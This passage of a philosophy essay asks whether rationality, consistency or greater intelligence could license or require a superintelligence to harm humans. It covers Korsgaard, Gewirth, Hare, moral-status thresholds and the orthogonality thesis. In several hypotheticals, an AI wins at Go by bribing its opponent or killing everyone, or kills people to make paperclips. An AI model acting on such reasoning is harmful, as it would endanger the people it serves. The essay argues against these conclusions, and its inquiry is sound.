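Korsgaard uses "humanity" to mean the capacity to reflect and act for reasons, not membership of the species. Critics doubt step 5 because it isn't obvious that the source of something valuable must itself be valuable. They object most to step 6. Caligula can agree that his victims' humanity matters to them just as his matters to him, and that their pain gives them an excellent reason to want him to stop. He still needs a further reason to care about their reasons.

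Even Korsgaard, one of the most ambitious defenders of the idea that morality is part of rationality, grants this. She thinks consistency can force people to admit that others have reasons of their own, but not to share those reasons. To show that they must share them, she uses a different argument, about whether reasons can be private at all.

Korsgaard begins with Wittgenstein's claim that there couldn't be a language that only one person could ever understand, because nothing would count as using a word wrongly. She thinks reasons are public in the same way. If you hear someone call your name, you can't hear it as mere noise, and if you keep walking you are ignoring them. Suppose you are tormenting a stranger, who asks, "How would you like it if someone did that to you?" You would not only dislike it but resent it, and think the other person was obliged to stop. You would think so because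 you are a person. The stranger is a person too, so you are obliged to stop.

An egoist could reply that this only describes how hard most people find it to ignore one another. Understanding someone's reason is also different from sharing it. A poker player may understand why her opponent wants her to fold, but that gives her no reason to fold. Caligula understands screams better than most people do, but he need not share his victims' reasons for wanting the torture to stop. He may resent being tortured himself, but he could regard his resentment as a mere feeling, or give it up, without giving up his goal. Korsgaard's description of ordinary conversation is convincing, but it doesn't show that someone who refuses to join in has reasoned badly. Barros, who defends Street's version of constructivism, also finds Korsgaard's argument unsupported.

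### From needing freedom to having a right to it

Alan Gewirth tried to reach a similar conclusion from even less. His "Principle of Generic Consistency" requires every agent to respect other people's rights to freedom and wellbeing as well as their own. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019), in *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*, set out the main steps, which Gewirth meant each agent to go through in the first person:

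1. I act voluntarily for some purpose.
2. I regard this purpose as good.
3. I need freedom and wellbeing to achieve any purpose whatsoever.
4. So my freedom and wellbeing are necessary goods, at least for me.
5. So I have a claim right to them, meaning that other people have a duty to respect them.
6. So every agent has a claim right to freedom and wellbeing.

Gewirth thought the last step was purely logical. If I have the right because I am an agent, then every other agent has it too. The problem is the earlier step, from needing something to having a right to it. Two castaways may each need the last of the water to do anything at all, and fight over it, without either thinking the other has a duty to hand it over. Gewirth could answer that an agent who claims no such right would have to accept that others may take what he needs, which no agent can do. But a chess player can do everything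 possible to save her queen without thinking her opponent would wrong her by taking it.

The gap is easier to see in symbols. Let L(x) stand for "everyone leaves x's freedom and wellbeing alone", and let S(x, *p*) stand for "x's own standpoint supports the demand that *p*". If my need for freedom supports my demand for it, then the same goes for every agent:

∀x S(x, L(x)), or "each agent's standpoint supports leaving that agent alone".

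Gewirth needs something stronger:

∀x ∀y S(y, L(x)), or "each agent's standpoint supports leaving every agent alone".

The second claim doesn't follow from the first, so Caligula can accept the first without changing how he acts. Bernard Williams made a similar criticism of Gewirth, and it applies equally well to Korsgaard's step 6.

Fuenmayor and Benzmüller tested Gewirth's argument with a proof assistant, a computer program that checks whether a conclusion follows from its premises, and found the argument valid after some minor repairs. This doesn't answer critics who think that needing freedom doesn't create a right to it, because they will reject one of the premises. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller don't claim to have answered these critics, and say that they aren't defending Gewirth's theory.

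Kornai, Bukatin and Zombori (2023) hope to use Gewirth's principle to make AI safe in *Safety without alignment*. They expect any human values that developers build into an AI to fade as it develops, but its rationality only to increase. If Gewirth is right, any AI that acts purposefully and reasons well is bound to respect the freedom and wellbeing of other agents, including humans, and the better it reasons, the safer it should be. They describe much of this as a research plan. The plan would fail if the AI could reason like Caligula, and the proof doesn't show that it couldn't.

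### Why be an agent?

Korsgaard and Gewirth both try to derive moral requirements from what it is to be an agent, an approach philosophers call constitutivism. Enoch (2006), in *Agency, shmagency*, objects that this couldn't work even if every step of the derivation were sound. The rules of chess determine how a bishop moves, but they only matter to you if you have some reason to play chess. Similarly, if being an agent required valuing humanity, Caligula could reply that he is "perfectly happy being a shmagent", Enoch's word for a being very like an agent that lacks whatever aim agency requires. He would go on doing exactly what he did before, even though it wouldn't count as action.

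Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, replies that people can't leave agency the way they can leave a game of chess, because anything they go on to do on purpose is also an exercise of agency. They can also step outside chess to ask whether it is worth playing, but they can't step outside agency to ask whether it is worth being an agent, because asking for reasons and weighing them is part of what agents do. Even someone deciding whether to end her life is acting as an agent while she decides. A shmagent who joins the debate and demands a reason is therefore already acting as the agent he claims not to be.

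*Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism* argues instead that agency could give agents reasons to act even if there were no reason to be an agent. *The Shmagency Question* (2015) also concludes that philosophers have greatly overestimated the objection, arguing that both sides have misunderstood where the authority of agency's norm comes from.

Ferrero's reply seems right within its limits, but it doesn't rule out Caligula's values. On Ferrero's account, nobody can escape acting for reasons and asking for and giving them. Caligula does all of this, and he could defend his plans at length. To show that his values are irrational, a constitutivist has to show that respect for others is also part of agency, and Ferrero deliberately leaves aside whether substantive norms like that can be derived. The more the constitutivist includes in the idea of agency, the easier it is for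 Caligula to say that he never committed himself to being an agent in that sense.

### Could reason require harm?

If rationality consists only of coherence, true beliefs and effective means, then Caligula and a doctor who spends her life relieving pain are both rational. Consistency in this thin sense doesn't require any moral conclusion about humanity. If Korsgaard or Gewirth is right, consistency requires people to respect everyone who acts for reasons, which includes most humans, although infants would need a further argument. *Which Moral Requirements Does Constitutivism Support?* (2016) examines one such account, which requires people not to interfere with others' exercise of rational agency. Killing people violates that requirement. The argument that a consistent morality must endorse harming humanity therefore fails on both views, because thin consistency requires no moral conclusion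 and the richer kind requires respect for people.

There are positions in between. On Chappell's view of the Tuesday man, for example, rationality requires only some concern for one's own future. A defender of the consistency argument needs a notion of rationality as demanding as Kant's but with very different requirements.

The most promising candidate is the idea that reason requires people to care about agony whichever day it falls on and, by the same logic, whoever feels it. Some utilitarians think reason does require this impartial concern. But the second step moves from what matters to me to what matters to everyone, and Korsgaard's and Gewirth's arguments have trouble with the same move. If it succeeds, it first shows that Caligula should stop. The defender would still need the empirical premise and the licence to harm people, and someone who cares impartially about everyone's pain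 can reject both.

Alternatively, there might be a moral fact that humanity ought to end, which every fully rational being would recognise. People who disagreed would then be mistaken but not inconsistent, just as someone can be consistent and wrong about the height of a mountain. Even this fact might not settle what anyone should do. Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, asks us to imagine that we ought to kill one person to save five, but that we "ought-twin" not to, where ought-twin is a different property. Someone could know both facts and still have to decide which to act on.

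Many realists would reply that knowing what you ought to do just is settling what to do. Clarke-Doane answers that if "settling" is one more fact, it will have a twin too, and if it is a commitment, then the commitment settles what to do, rather than the fact. This argument is controversial, but if it is right, even perfect knowledge of morality wouldn't force a rational being to turn against humanity.

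The Kantian view also has a weakness that a critic of humanity might exploit. Korsgaard thinks that other animals can also obligate people, because an animal's cry, like a person's words, is more than noise. She says little about what these obligations require, and accepts that obligations can conflict. The critic could use her premises to argue that people must stop what they do to animals. But those premises give humans claims too, so any argument for harming humans has to explain why their treatment of animals would cancel those claims.

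## If humans kill animals, must consistency let a stronger being kill humans?

The most common version of the consistency argument starts from how people treat animals. Many people who eat meat say it's all right to kill pigs and cows because these animals are so much less intelligent than we are. A superintelligence would be much more intelligent than we are, so if we have to judge similar cases the same way, it seems we would have to let it kill us.

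*Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status* (2021) gives a more careful version. Suppose a runaway trolley is about to hit a human, and you can divert it onto a track where it will kill five sheep. Most people think you may divert it, because humans have a higher moral status than sheep, meaning that their interests count for more in their own right. But beings with a higher status than ours might then think they could kill many of us to save one of them, and that they could eat us and experiment on us.

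At most, this argument permits a superintelligence to kill humans. Someone who may kill a pig for bacon may also leave it alone, so showing that a superintelligence ought to kill anybody would take a further argument. The argument also doesn't apply to vegetarians who never accepted that intelligence justifies killing. The fact that other humans kill animals doesn't change this, just as burglary victims don't lose their rights because burglary is common.

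### Three ways out

Let G(x, y) stand for "x is far more intelligent than y", and K(x, y) for "x may kill y for x's own benefit". Call the superintelligence *s* and humans *h*. A meat-eater who defends her diet in the usual way, and doesn't want a superintelligence to eat her, holds three claims:

1. ∀x ∀y (G(x, y) → K(x, y)), or "anyone may kill beings far less intelligent than themselves".
2. G(s, h), or "a superintelligence would be far more intelligent than humans".
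3. ¬K(s, h), or "a superintelligence may not kill humans for its own benefit".

These can't all be true. If she grants the claim about the superintelligence's abilities, she still has at least three ways to become consistent:

- She can accept that the superintelligence may kill humans.
- She can stop killing animals on the ground that they are less intelligent.
- She can name a relevant difference between the two cases, and replace her principle with one that mentions it.

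Logic alone can show us that these claims can't all be true, but not which one is false. To decide that, we have to ask which claims we have most reason to believe. Most people are far surer that nobody may kill them for food than that a gap in intelligence justifies killing, so it would be odd for them to give up the first belief to keep the second.

Some philosophers don't base moral status on differences in intelligence. Tom Regan thought that every creature with beliefs, desires, memory and a sense of the future has the same moral status. Peter Singer gives equal weight to comparable interests, whichever species has them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status*, Singer still thinks death is much worse for an ordinary adult human than for most animals, which is a reason to save a human before a rabbit even if both have the same status.

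The most obvious difference between humans and pigs is their species. Bernard Williams thought "it's a human being" was a perfectly good reason for humans to favour one another. *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status* replies that this seems compelling only because we belong to the favoured group, and that white supremacists find "he's white" compelling too. Williams's reason also offers little protection against a superintelligence, because if every kind of being may favour its own kind, superintelligences may favour theirs.

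### A threshold or a ladder?

A better candidate is the ability to reason and plan, because whether a being has it doesn't depend on how intelligent the killer is. A superintelligence would be more intelligent than humans, just as humans are more intelligent than other animals, but humans would still be able to reason about what to do.

On a threshold view, any being that reaches the threshold has full moral status, however far above it the being is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, full status usually means that there is an extremely strong reason not to kill the being, even to save several others, and that the pleasure somebody would get from killing it doesn't count at all. The philosopher Allen Buchanan defends a view like this, on which reasoning better doesn't give someone a higher status. A superintelligence would then have the same moral status as us, so killing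 us for its own benefit would be as wrong as one human killing another for that reason.

The alternative is that moral status rises with ability without limit. This would put a superintelligence above us, but it would also put some humans above others. If intelligence is what matters, cleverer people would have a stronger right not to be killed. Most people find this unacceptable, so they have a reason unrelated to AI to prefer the threshold.

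However, thresholds also have problems. If the difference between a human and a superintelligence doesn't affect their status, it's hard to see why the difference between a mouse and a dolphin should. It's also hard to say where the threshold should go. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* describes a threshold at 5 on a scale of ability, where a being at 4 has a status of 4 and a being at 6 has a status of 10. Nobody has a principled reason for choosing 5 rather than 4 or 6, so the paper argues that crossing the threshold should make only a moderate difference. It concludes that we can't, in a principled way, hold both that all persons are equal and that persons rank far above animals.

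This problem weakens the case for eating meat, but it does little to support a superintelligence's case for killing humans. The paper treats it as a reason to give up the claim that humans are superior to animals, which would mean treating animals better. *Rawls and Animal Moral Personality* also argues that some animals could meet John Rawls's threshold, which requires a sense of justice and a conception of the good, though to a smaller degree than most humans do. Including infants again requires a further argument, such as one from their potential to develop sophisticated reasoning.

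Agar (2012), in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, argues that there could be more than one threshold for moral status. A language school might put everyone with a moderate knowledge of Spanish in the same class, although some know much more than others, and still have an advanced class. Similarly, all humans could be equal while beings far beyond the human range had a higher status. Agar thinks we would struggle to say what qualified them for it, because anyone who properly understood the relevant kind of reasoning could do it, and so would already have the status. He thinks we should defer on the question to sincere beings who are cleverer than us, as he defers to mathematicians who tell him that 0.999… equals 1.

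Agar may be right that a higher status is possible, but a being could have such a status without humans losing any protection. Jeff McMahan, whose view Agar discusses, thinks that even humans aren't absolutely inviolable, since it could be right to sacrifice a few power-station workers to stop a reactor from destroying a town. Suppose it would be right to kill one human to save 10,000. It might still be wrong to kill one being of higher status to save the same number. The higher being would then have more protection than we do, but the reasons against eating a human would be as strong as before.

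The danger to humans comes when their interests conflict with a higher being's. If a rescuer could save only one of the two, the higher being would come first, and Agar thinks such beings might be right to spare themselves suffering by redirecting it to us. He concludes that we shouldn't create them, because we have no duty to, and if we don't, nobody's needs will take precedence over ours. Ingmar Persson objects that Agar is biased towards humans, since these beings would treat us only as morality allowed. Agar answers that justice puts the worst off first, and that humans would be the worst off. So someone who believes in a status above ours can consistently use that belief to argue for protecting humanity.

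### Beings to whom we are animals

The 2026 forum post *moral extension risk* raises a worry about beings "that are to us as we are to animals". They might be more intelligent and happier than us, suffer less and make richer art. The post reports difficulty constructing a stable moral framework that ranks humans above animals without mentioning either, and that leaves no room for anything above humans.

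A threshold does all of this. "Every being that can reason and plan has full status, and nothing has more" mentions no species and is consistent. The author considers this reply but has trouble accepting it, partly because a superintelligence might then use all its resources to make as many beings as possible just above the threshold. That would follow only if it also had a duty to create more beings with full status. Parents who respect their daughter's rights don't thereby have a duty to give her ten siblings. (Some utilitarians do think we should create happy beings, but they don't get this from the threshold.)

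Schwitzgebel's *Superhuman Moral Standing* also asks how to count minds that can merge and split. One example is a "fission-fusion monster", which can divide into a hundred copies and later rejoin. There may be no fact about whether it counts as one person or a hundred. A threshold doesn't solve this problem, which would be serious if we had to choose between rescuing the monster and rescuing five humans. But a hundred people have no right to kill a man just because they all want his house, so the monster wouldn't gain a right to kill us by dividing.

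Schwitzgebel also suggests that some beings might have a morally important property that we can't imagine, just as a sea turtle can't understand cryptocurrency. Anyone who thinks moral standing rests on several features has no clear reason to assume that humans have all of them. A moral standing higher than ours is therefore possible, but someone can deny that it exists without contradicting herself.

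In the post's most worrying example, people plan a dam without considering the squirrels in the valley, and a superintelligence might harm us through the same disregard, without deliberately killing us. If humans have full status, it would have to consider us before flooding the valley. It might still do very little to help us, because the reason to aid beings with full status is weaker than the reason not to kill them. And an AI could still learn the ladder from human data, as the author fears, even though the threshold is consistent.

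### Changing places

R. M. Hare, an Oxford philosopher, thought that judging like cases alike could settle far more than this. He held that someone who says "I ought to do this" prescribes that anyone in the same kind of situation should do it, including when the speaker is on the receiving end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* gives his example of a creditor who can have his debtor imprisoned but also owes money to someone else. If the creditor says he ought to imprison his debtor, he has to accept that his own creditor should imprison him. He probably won't accept that, so he can't honestly make the judgement.

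Hare pointed out that a universal rule doesn't have to be broad. "Always give true evidence on oath" covers fewer acts than "always tell the truth", but both apply to everyone. So "never kill a being that can reason" is just as universal as "never kill anything". Even "never kill a human" is universal, because "human" is a general term, not somebody's name. This doesn't settle whether being human is morally relevant.

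Under Hare's test, the meat-eater must ask whether she would let a cleverer being kill her for food. If she wouldn't, the test counts against her principle about intelligence and gives her no reason to offer herself to the superintelligence.

But some people would pass the test. The main example in Hare's *Toleration and Fanaticism* (1963) is a fascist who overrides other people's interests for the sake of an ideal. Hare imagined a Nazi who wants all Jews killed, and who sincerely wants the same for himself if he turns out to be Jewish. Such a fanatic is consistent. *Can Fanaticism Be Distinguished from Moral Idealism?* (1977) concludes that, on Hare's view, logic doesn't stop anyone from becoming one. Someone could be a fanatic about intelligence in the same way and welcome being killed by a superior mind, but the rest of us can reject his ideal just as consistently.

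Hare later tried to close this gap in *Moral Thinking* (1981), arguing that anyone who fully imagines being in each person's place will arrive at preference utilitarianism, the view that we should satisfy people's preferences as far as possible, giving more weight to stronger ones. The fanatic's ideal would then be one preference among many and would be very unlikely to outweigh those of all his victims.

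Rabinowicz (2009), in *Preference Utilitarianism by Way of Preference Change?*, illustrates the argument with a professor at home whose two students have arrived at the department and are waiting for him. He wants to cycle to the office, with a strength of 4. John and Mary want him to drive because it's faster, with strengths of 3 and 2. Hare's reasoning goes like this:

1. If the professor judges that he ought to cycle, he must prescribe the same for the cases where he is John or Mary, with their preferences.
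2. When he fully understands what he would want in their places, he comes to have equally strong preferences about those cases.
3. He now has all three preferences himself, so he can weigh them as he would weigh his own conflicting desires.
4. Since 4 − 3 − 2 = −1, he ought to drive.

The second step is doubtful. I might know that if I were a sadist I would want to cause pain, without now wanting my sadistic self to get what he wants. But the main difficulty Rabinowicz discusses is in the third step, because the professor's preferences don't conflict. One is about the actual situation, and the others are about imaginary situations in which he is a student, so cycling today doesn't frustrate them.

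Hare could insist that the professor find one prescription for all three situations. But the professor would then choose cycling, because his preference of 4 outweighs John's 3 in one imaginary case and Mary's 2 in the other, and the students' preferences never combine. Persson suggests that the professor should pretend not to know which of the three people he is. Cycling would then have an expected value of (4 − 3 − 2) ÷ 3 = −⅓, so he should drive. This is the utilitarian answer, but it depends on a pretence that Hare didn't want, and the professor could reasonably reply that he knows who he is.

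Even philosophers sympathetic to Hare don't think the logic of moral language is enough to establish utilitarianism. Singer (1990), in *Reasoning towards utilitarianism*, agrees with J. L. Mackie that analysing the meanings of words can't compel anyone to be a utilitarian, though he thinks further arguments could support Hare's conclusion. Daskal (2019), in *Rethinking Hare's Analysis of Moral Thinking*, defends a more modest version of Hare's analysis that constrains people's moral judgements but doesn't establish utilitarianism by itself.

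If Hare's argument worked, a superintelligence would have to give full weight to every human's wish to stay alive. Suppose it wants three people dead with a strength of 8, and each of them wants to live with a strength of 3. The total is 8 − 9 = −1, so it ought to spare them. If its preference had a strength of 10, the total would be +1 and it ought to kill them, and universalizability doesn't determine which strength is right.

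## Does greater intelligence lead to particular values?

Greater intelligence doesn't guarantee any particular values, if "intelligence" means skill at achieving goals. Philosophers disagree about whether a very intelligent mind would also discover moral truths and act on them. The question matters because a defender of the consistency argument could drop the appeal to consistency and suggest instead that any sufficiently intelligent mind would see that humanity ought to end.

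The usual reply is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent could have almost any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it is. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) describes intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". An AI far cleverer than any human might want only to count the grains of sand on Boracay, or to calculate the digits of pi for ever.

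Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean, roughly, skill at predicting, planning and finding the means to an end. A tax adviser can use this skill to help her clients pay what they owe or to hide their money, and getting better at it doesn't determine which she will do. The man Parfit imagines, who doesn't care about agony on future Tuesdays, could be highly intelligent in this sense even if he is irrational in a richer sense.

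Bostrom allows for a few exceptions. A very simple system may not have room for a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid probably won't stay intelligent for long.

Hume's view that beliefs alone can't move anyone to act would support the thesis, but Bostrom argues that the thesis doesn't need it. Suppose Hume was wrong, and some moral beliefs do motivate whoever holds them. A superintelligence could still have an immoral goal for any of these reasons:

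- It has other desires that are strong enough to override the moral beliefs.
- It never acquires those beliefs, however intelligent it becomes.
- Its mind is so alien that it has nothing like human beliefs and desires, although it still pursues a goal effectively.

### Possible, buildable or likely?

People use the name "orthogonality thesis" for claims of very different strengths:

| Version | What it claims | What would refute it |
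|---|---|---|
| Possible | Highly intelligent agents could have more or less any final goal | A large class of goals that no highly intelligent agent could have |
| Buildable | People able to build a superintelligence could give it more or less any final goal | A large class of goals that builders would always fail to give it |
| Uninformative | An AI's intelligence is no evidence about its goals | A link between intelligence and goals among the AIs people build |
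| Equally easy | No goal is harder to give an AI than any other | One goal that is harder than another |

Bostrom argues that such agents are possible, but he doesn't think all goals are equally easy to give an AI. He thinks it would be easier to build one that counts sand than one with human values. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) also relies on a modest version of the claim, that making a system very intelligent doesn't guarantee it will care about human welfare or the moral good.

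Intelligence could therefore be evidence of good values even if it doesn't guarantee them. More capable AI systems tend to agree better with human moral intuitions, but Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, attribute this largely to deliberate safety training. They also ran nine studies with 3,895 participants to test whether people expect more intelligent machines to be more moral. In two of the studies, people rated an AI, read about a breakthrough that rapidly increased its intelligence, and then rated it as both more moral and more dangerous than before. If people make this inference so readily, their feeling that a brilliant machine would surely be good is weak evidence that it would be.

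Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends the thesis without relying on any theory of motivation. He sets aside goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals too complex to use, such as one that the agent needs twenty years to look up. He then argues that if no efficient agent could have some other goal G, a society with a million years and enormous resources couldn't design an agent that did, and neither training nor evolution could produce one. A human society that badly wanted G would also be unable to achieve it. This is hard to believe, given how effectively human societies have organised themselves for conquest and genocide.

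Armstrong also imagines an "Oracle", a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about what would happen if someone took a given action. Suppose we connect it to an AI of ordinary human ability whose goal is G. The second AI asks the Oracle which of its options would best achieve G, and takes that option. Together they form a superintelligent system with goal G, so anyone who thinks such a system is impossible must also think that nobody could build an Oracle.

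Any good planner has to predict the results of wicked acts, if only to avoid them, just as a pharmacist has to know which doses kill. To argue that a truly intelligent Oracle would refuse to help with a wicked plan, a critic would have to show that nobody could ever use those predictions for another purpose.

It is also unclear why all superintelligences should end up with the same goals. Armstrong points out that builders with immoral aims would try to stop their AI from becoming moral, and they would have to fail every time for all superintelligences to be moral. If they failed by making mistakes, we might expect their AIs to end up with all sorts of goals. He grants that this doesn't prove that people could build a superintelligence with any goal they liked, but it does make that more likely.

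### Would a superintelligence question its goals?

Müller and Cannon accept the thesis for instrumental intelligence, the skill at reaching goals that Bostrom has in mind. They object to its place in the standard argument that AI could wipe out humanity, which they set out like this:

1. People may well build a superintelligent AI, and they wouldn't be able to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
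3. So superintelligent AI threatens humanity's existence.

Müller and Cannon think that "intelligence" changes meaning between the premises. The first premise is about general intelligence, the kind humans have but much more of it, which includes the ability to step back from a task and ask whether it is worth doing. An adult playing chess with a young child may decide that the child's enjoyment matters more than winning, or leave the game because something more important has come up. The second premise seems true only of instrumental intelligence, which takes the goal as given.

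Müller and Cannon use the example of a hugely improved game-playing AI. People who fear such systems imagine it working out that it could win at Go by bribing its opponent or killing everybody. To think of this, the AI must already have thought about the world beyond the board. Müller and Cannon ask why it would never go on to consider that some things matter more than winning at Go.

They consider four possible answers: the AI can't reflect on its goals, it can but doesn't, it reflects but never changes them, or it changes them but doesn't act on the new ones. Häggström rules out the first because a superintelligence can do whatever humans can, and the last because an AI's goals are simply whatever it acts to achieve. He thinks how often it would reflect is an open question, but he expects that it would very rarely change its final goal, because it would need some standard for comparing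 goals, and the only one it has is the goal it started with.

Suppose an AI that wants paperclips considers switching its goal to protecting ecosystems. It would choose whichever goal leads to more paperclips, which is nearly always the one it already has. Häggström describes an exception in which a more powerful AI threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the first AI takes up conservation, and offers 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips in return. The first AI accepts only because switching leads to more paperclips.

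Häggström agrees that the Go-playing AI could consider the idea that killing everyone would be bad, but the AI might not believe it. A more intelligent mind is less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese, because that claim is false. Likewise, if "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go" for this AI, it will reject the claim that killing everyone is bad if killing everyone wouldn't reduce its wins.

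This reply assumes that "bad" has no meaning independent of the AI's goal. Häggström admits that his reasoning is partly circular here, because it assumes that a mind can keep a stable final goal whatever the moral facts are. If there are moral facts that motivate anyone who learns them, most of his reasoning fails.

Müller and Cannon are right that we usually think of reflecting on goals as part of intelligence. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) calls this reflection wisdom instead, and argues that a system can be intelligent without it. But a system that can outplan every human and never seriously doubts its goal could kill us whether or not we call it generally intelligent. Müller and Cannon would need to show that nothing could plan that well without also coming to question its goal.

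### Learning ethics along with everything else

In *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial* (2020), Peter Railton describes sensitivity to ethical concerns as a reliable capacity to detect ethically relevant features and respond to them appropriately. He thinks this capacity may share a root with the general capacity to learn about the world, and cites the cognitive deficits of psychopaths as evidence. If they do share a root, an AI might not be able to lose one capacity without serious damage to the other.

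Railton's hypothesis is compatible with Bostrom's version of the thesis, because Railton doesn't claim that every possible superintelligence would be moral. But his hypothesis conflicts with the claim that we can learn nothing about an agent's goals from its intelligence.

Dung replies that detecting ethically relevant features is different from caring about them. A con artist may notice a widow's loneliness before her friends do and use it to rob her. Railton could answer that the con artist lacks the full capacity because he doesn't respond appropriately to her loneliness. But Railton would then have to show that general intelligence requires more than the con artist has. Evidence about psychopaths may also have little bearing on machines built in a completely different way.

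Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, has a more detailed argument, which he offers as devil's advocate:

1. Even "make as many paperclips as possible" is too vague to program in full. The AI would need to know whether staples count, and whether a clip 20 nanometres long counts.
2. So the AI has to learn its final goal, which it does by adjusting its goals and beliefs until they fit together.
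3. An AI that can copy itself will see no sharp line between its future self and its successors, so it will want its goals to fit with theirs.
4. By the same reasoning, its own goals should fit with those of its predecessors, who include the people who designed it.
5. There is no sharp line between the designers' goals and everybody else's.
6. Fitting everybody's goals together is more or less what ethical reasoning is.

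On this account, the AI would work out why people wanted paperclips and would see that they serve no purpose once nobody is left to use them.

Petersen's description of how goals develop is plausible for people. When Scrooge comes to prefer warmth and company to money, he seems to have learned something about what is worth wanting, not just a better way to get what he always wanted. The fourth step is the doubtful one, because knowing what one's makers wanted isn't the same as wanting it. Natural selection shaped humans to have children, yet many people who know this still use contraception. Petersen also grants that the argument wouldn't apply to an AI with a goal simple enough to specify exactly, such as making copies of one precisely described paperclip.

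Petersen puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30%. Even if he is right, his argument doesn't support the view that a wise machine would end humanity, because the machine would be trying to respect the goals of all the people it knew about, and most people want to go on living.

### If there are moral facts

Moral realism offers a more direct route from intelligence to good values. Häggström (2018), in *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, considered it as one of four challenges to the standard picture of AI goals. The argument has three premises:

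1. Moral realism: some moral claims are true, whatever anyone thinks or wants.
2. These truths are knowable, so a superintelligence would know them.
3. Moral internalism: anyone who sincerely judges that she morally ought to do something is motivated to do it.

It follows that a superintelligence would be motivated to act morally. In his later reply to Müller and Cannon, Häggström calls this combination of premises the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and says he is sceptical of it.

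The premises aren't eccentric. Dung cites a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, in which 65% of metaethicists, who study the nature of morality, accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 26% towards anti-realism. For internalism the figure was 41%, against 45% for externalism, the view that someone can sincerely judge an act to be her duty and feel no pull towards it. (The survey didn't ask about moral scepticism, the view that nobody can know moral truths, but Dung says that few philosophers now defend it.)

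The argument needs both realism and internalism, though. If the two views were unrelated, we would expect about 27% of metaethicists to hold both (0.65 × 0.41). The true figure is probably lower, because realists are, Dung thinks, more likely than others to be externalists. Many internalists also claim only that moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, or accept that other motives can override the moral one. A superintelligence might not be normal in the relevant way, and a stronger motive might override its moral one.

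### Knowing what is right and caring about it

Dung grants the strongest form of internalism for the sake of argument, but still thinks a superintelligence could have terrible goals. He first distinguishes understanding from motivation. A superintelligence might be better than anyone at saying what people ought to do, yet want only paperclips. It could use this ability to revise its goal, but it would have no motive to do so, because a different goal would normally lead to fewer paperclips.

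People sometimes revise their deepest goals, which might suggest that an AI would too. Dung has two answers. First, we could think of final goals as basic drives, like the drive to breathe, which people don't revise. Second, we could accept that people revise their final goals but deny that AIs would have to, since training may fix an AI's goals independently of its reasoning. The first answer is unconvincing, because people give up lifelong ambitions and religions. The second is better, since the thesis requires only that some possible AIs differ from us.

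He then turns to internalism, and asks us to imagine an amoralist. She is a professor of moral philosophy who gives excellent advice and always knows which act other people would call wrong, but none of this affects what she wants. Externalists think she believes cruelty is wrong but doesn't care. Strong internalists say she doesn't really judge cruelty to be wrong. Perhaps she uses the word "wrong" only to mean "what other people call wrong", or perhaps she doesn't fully grasp the concept.

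Internalists can accept that such a professor could exist. Their claim is about what counts as a moral judgement, and it doesn't predict that people who study ethics will become kind. Similarly, if a football fan is by definition someone who cares how a team does, a bookmaker could know every result since 1888 without being a fan, and learning more results won't make him one.

Let J stand for "it sincerely judges that it ought to spare humanity" and M for "it is motivated to spare humanity". Internalism gives us:

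J → M, or "if it makes the judgement, it has the motive".

This is equivalent to:

¬M → ¬J, or "if it has no motive, it isn't making the judgement".

Häggström's argument uses the first form and adds the premise that a superintelligence would make the judgement. Dung uses the second. If an AI says that killing is wrong but keeps killing people to make paperclips, internalism implies that it wasn't making a genuine moral judgement, though this wouldn't make the AI any less dangerous.

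An internalist could answer that the AI would then be missing something that ordinary people know, and so wouldn't be superior to us in every domain. That may be true, but the AI could still be superhuman at engineering, persuasion and strategy, which is all it would need to kill us. The objection succeeds only if those skills require caring about morality. Dung leaves open whether a system could learn such a wide range of skills whatever its goal, and this seems the right place to look for a flaw in the thesis.

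Moral understanding can still make an AI safer. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) notes that language models already understand morality well, which makes them less likely to exploit a badly worded instruction. An AI that wants to do what people mean will do it better if it understands them. The amoral professor has this understanding too, so it helps only if the AI also has the right motive.

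### How much should a realist worry?

A moral realist might still think these replies miss the point. A brilliant mind that is right about everything except evolution is possible but unlikely, since whatever made it brilliant would probably lead it to the evidence for evolution. In the same way, a mind that could master mathematics far beyond ours might well notice that agony is bad and that paperclips aren't worth making. Evolution didn't shape humans to do ethics or number theory, but our general ability to reason let us do both.

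The comparison works only if moral errors resemble errors about evolution. Someone who denies evolution has to explain away fossils and DNA, and will sooner or later contradict something else he believes. It's much less clear that Caligula has to contradict himself. If reasoning mainly makes a mind's views more consistent with each other, two minds that start from different values could each become perfectly coherent and never agree. Realists who think reason can grasp moral truths directly will reject this account of reasoning, and nobody has yet found a way to settle the dispute.

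A realist should therefore be less confident than an anti-realist that intelligence and values are independent. Suppose she thinks realism is 80% likely and that, if it's true, a superintelligence would have a 50% chance of both learning the moral truth and acting on it. She should then think there is at least a 40% chance that a superintelligence would be moral. This affects what she should expect of the AIs people actually build, but it doesn't show that an immoral one is impossible.

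*Superintelligence 9*, an online guide to discussing Bostrom's book, includes the suggestion that we should act as if the thesis were true for now, because realism and internalism are uncertain and a mistake could be disastrous. Häggström reasons similarly that the chance of a moral superintelligence lowers the risk to humanity without removing it. If an AI's final goal can change as the AI reflects, it might end up with the same goal wherever it starts, as the Tall Order implies, or there might be almost as many end goals as starting points. Häggström also describes a possibility between these extremes, which he credits to Armstrong, in which there are a moderate number of end goals and the designers' choices matter but don't settle everything.

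### Evolved values and discovered ones

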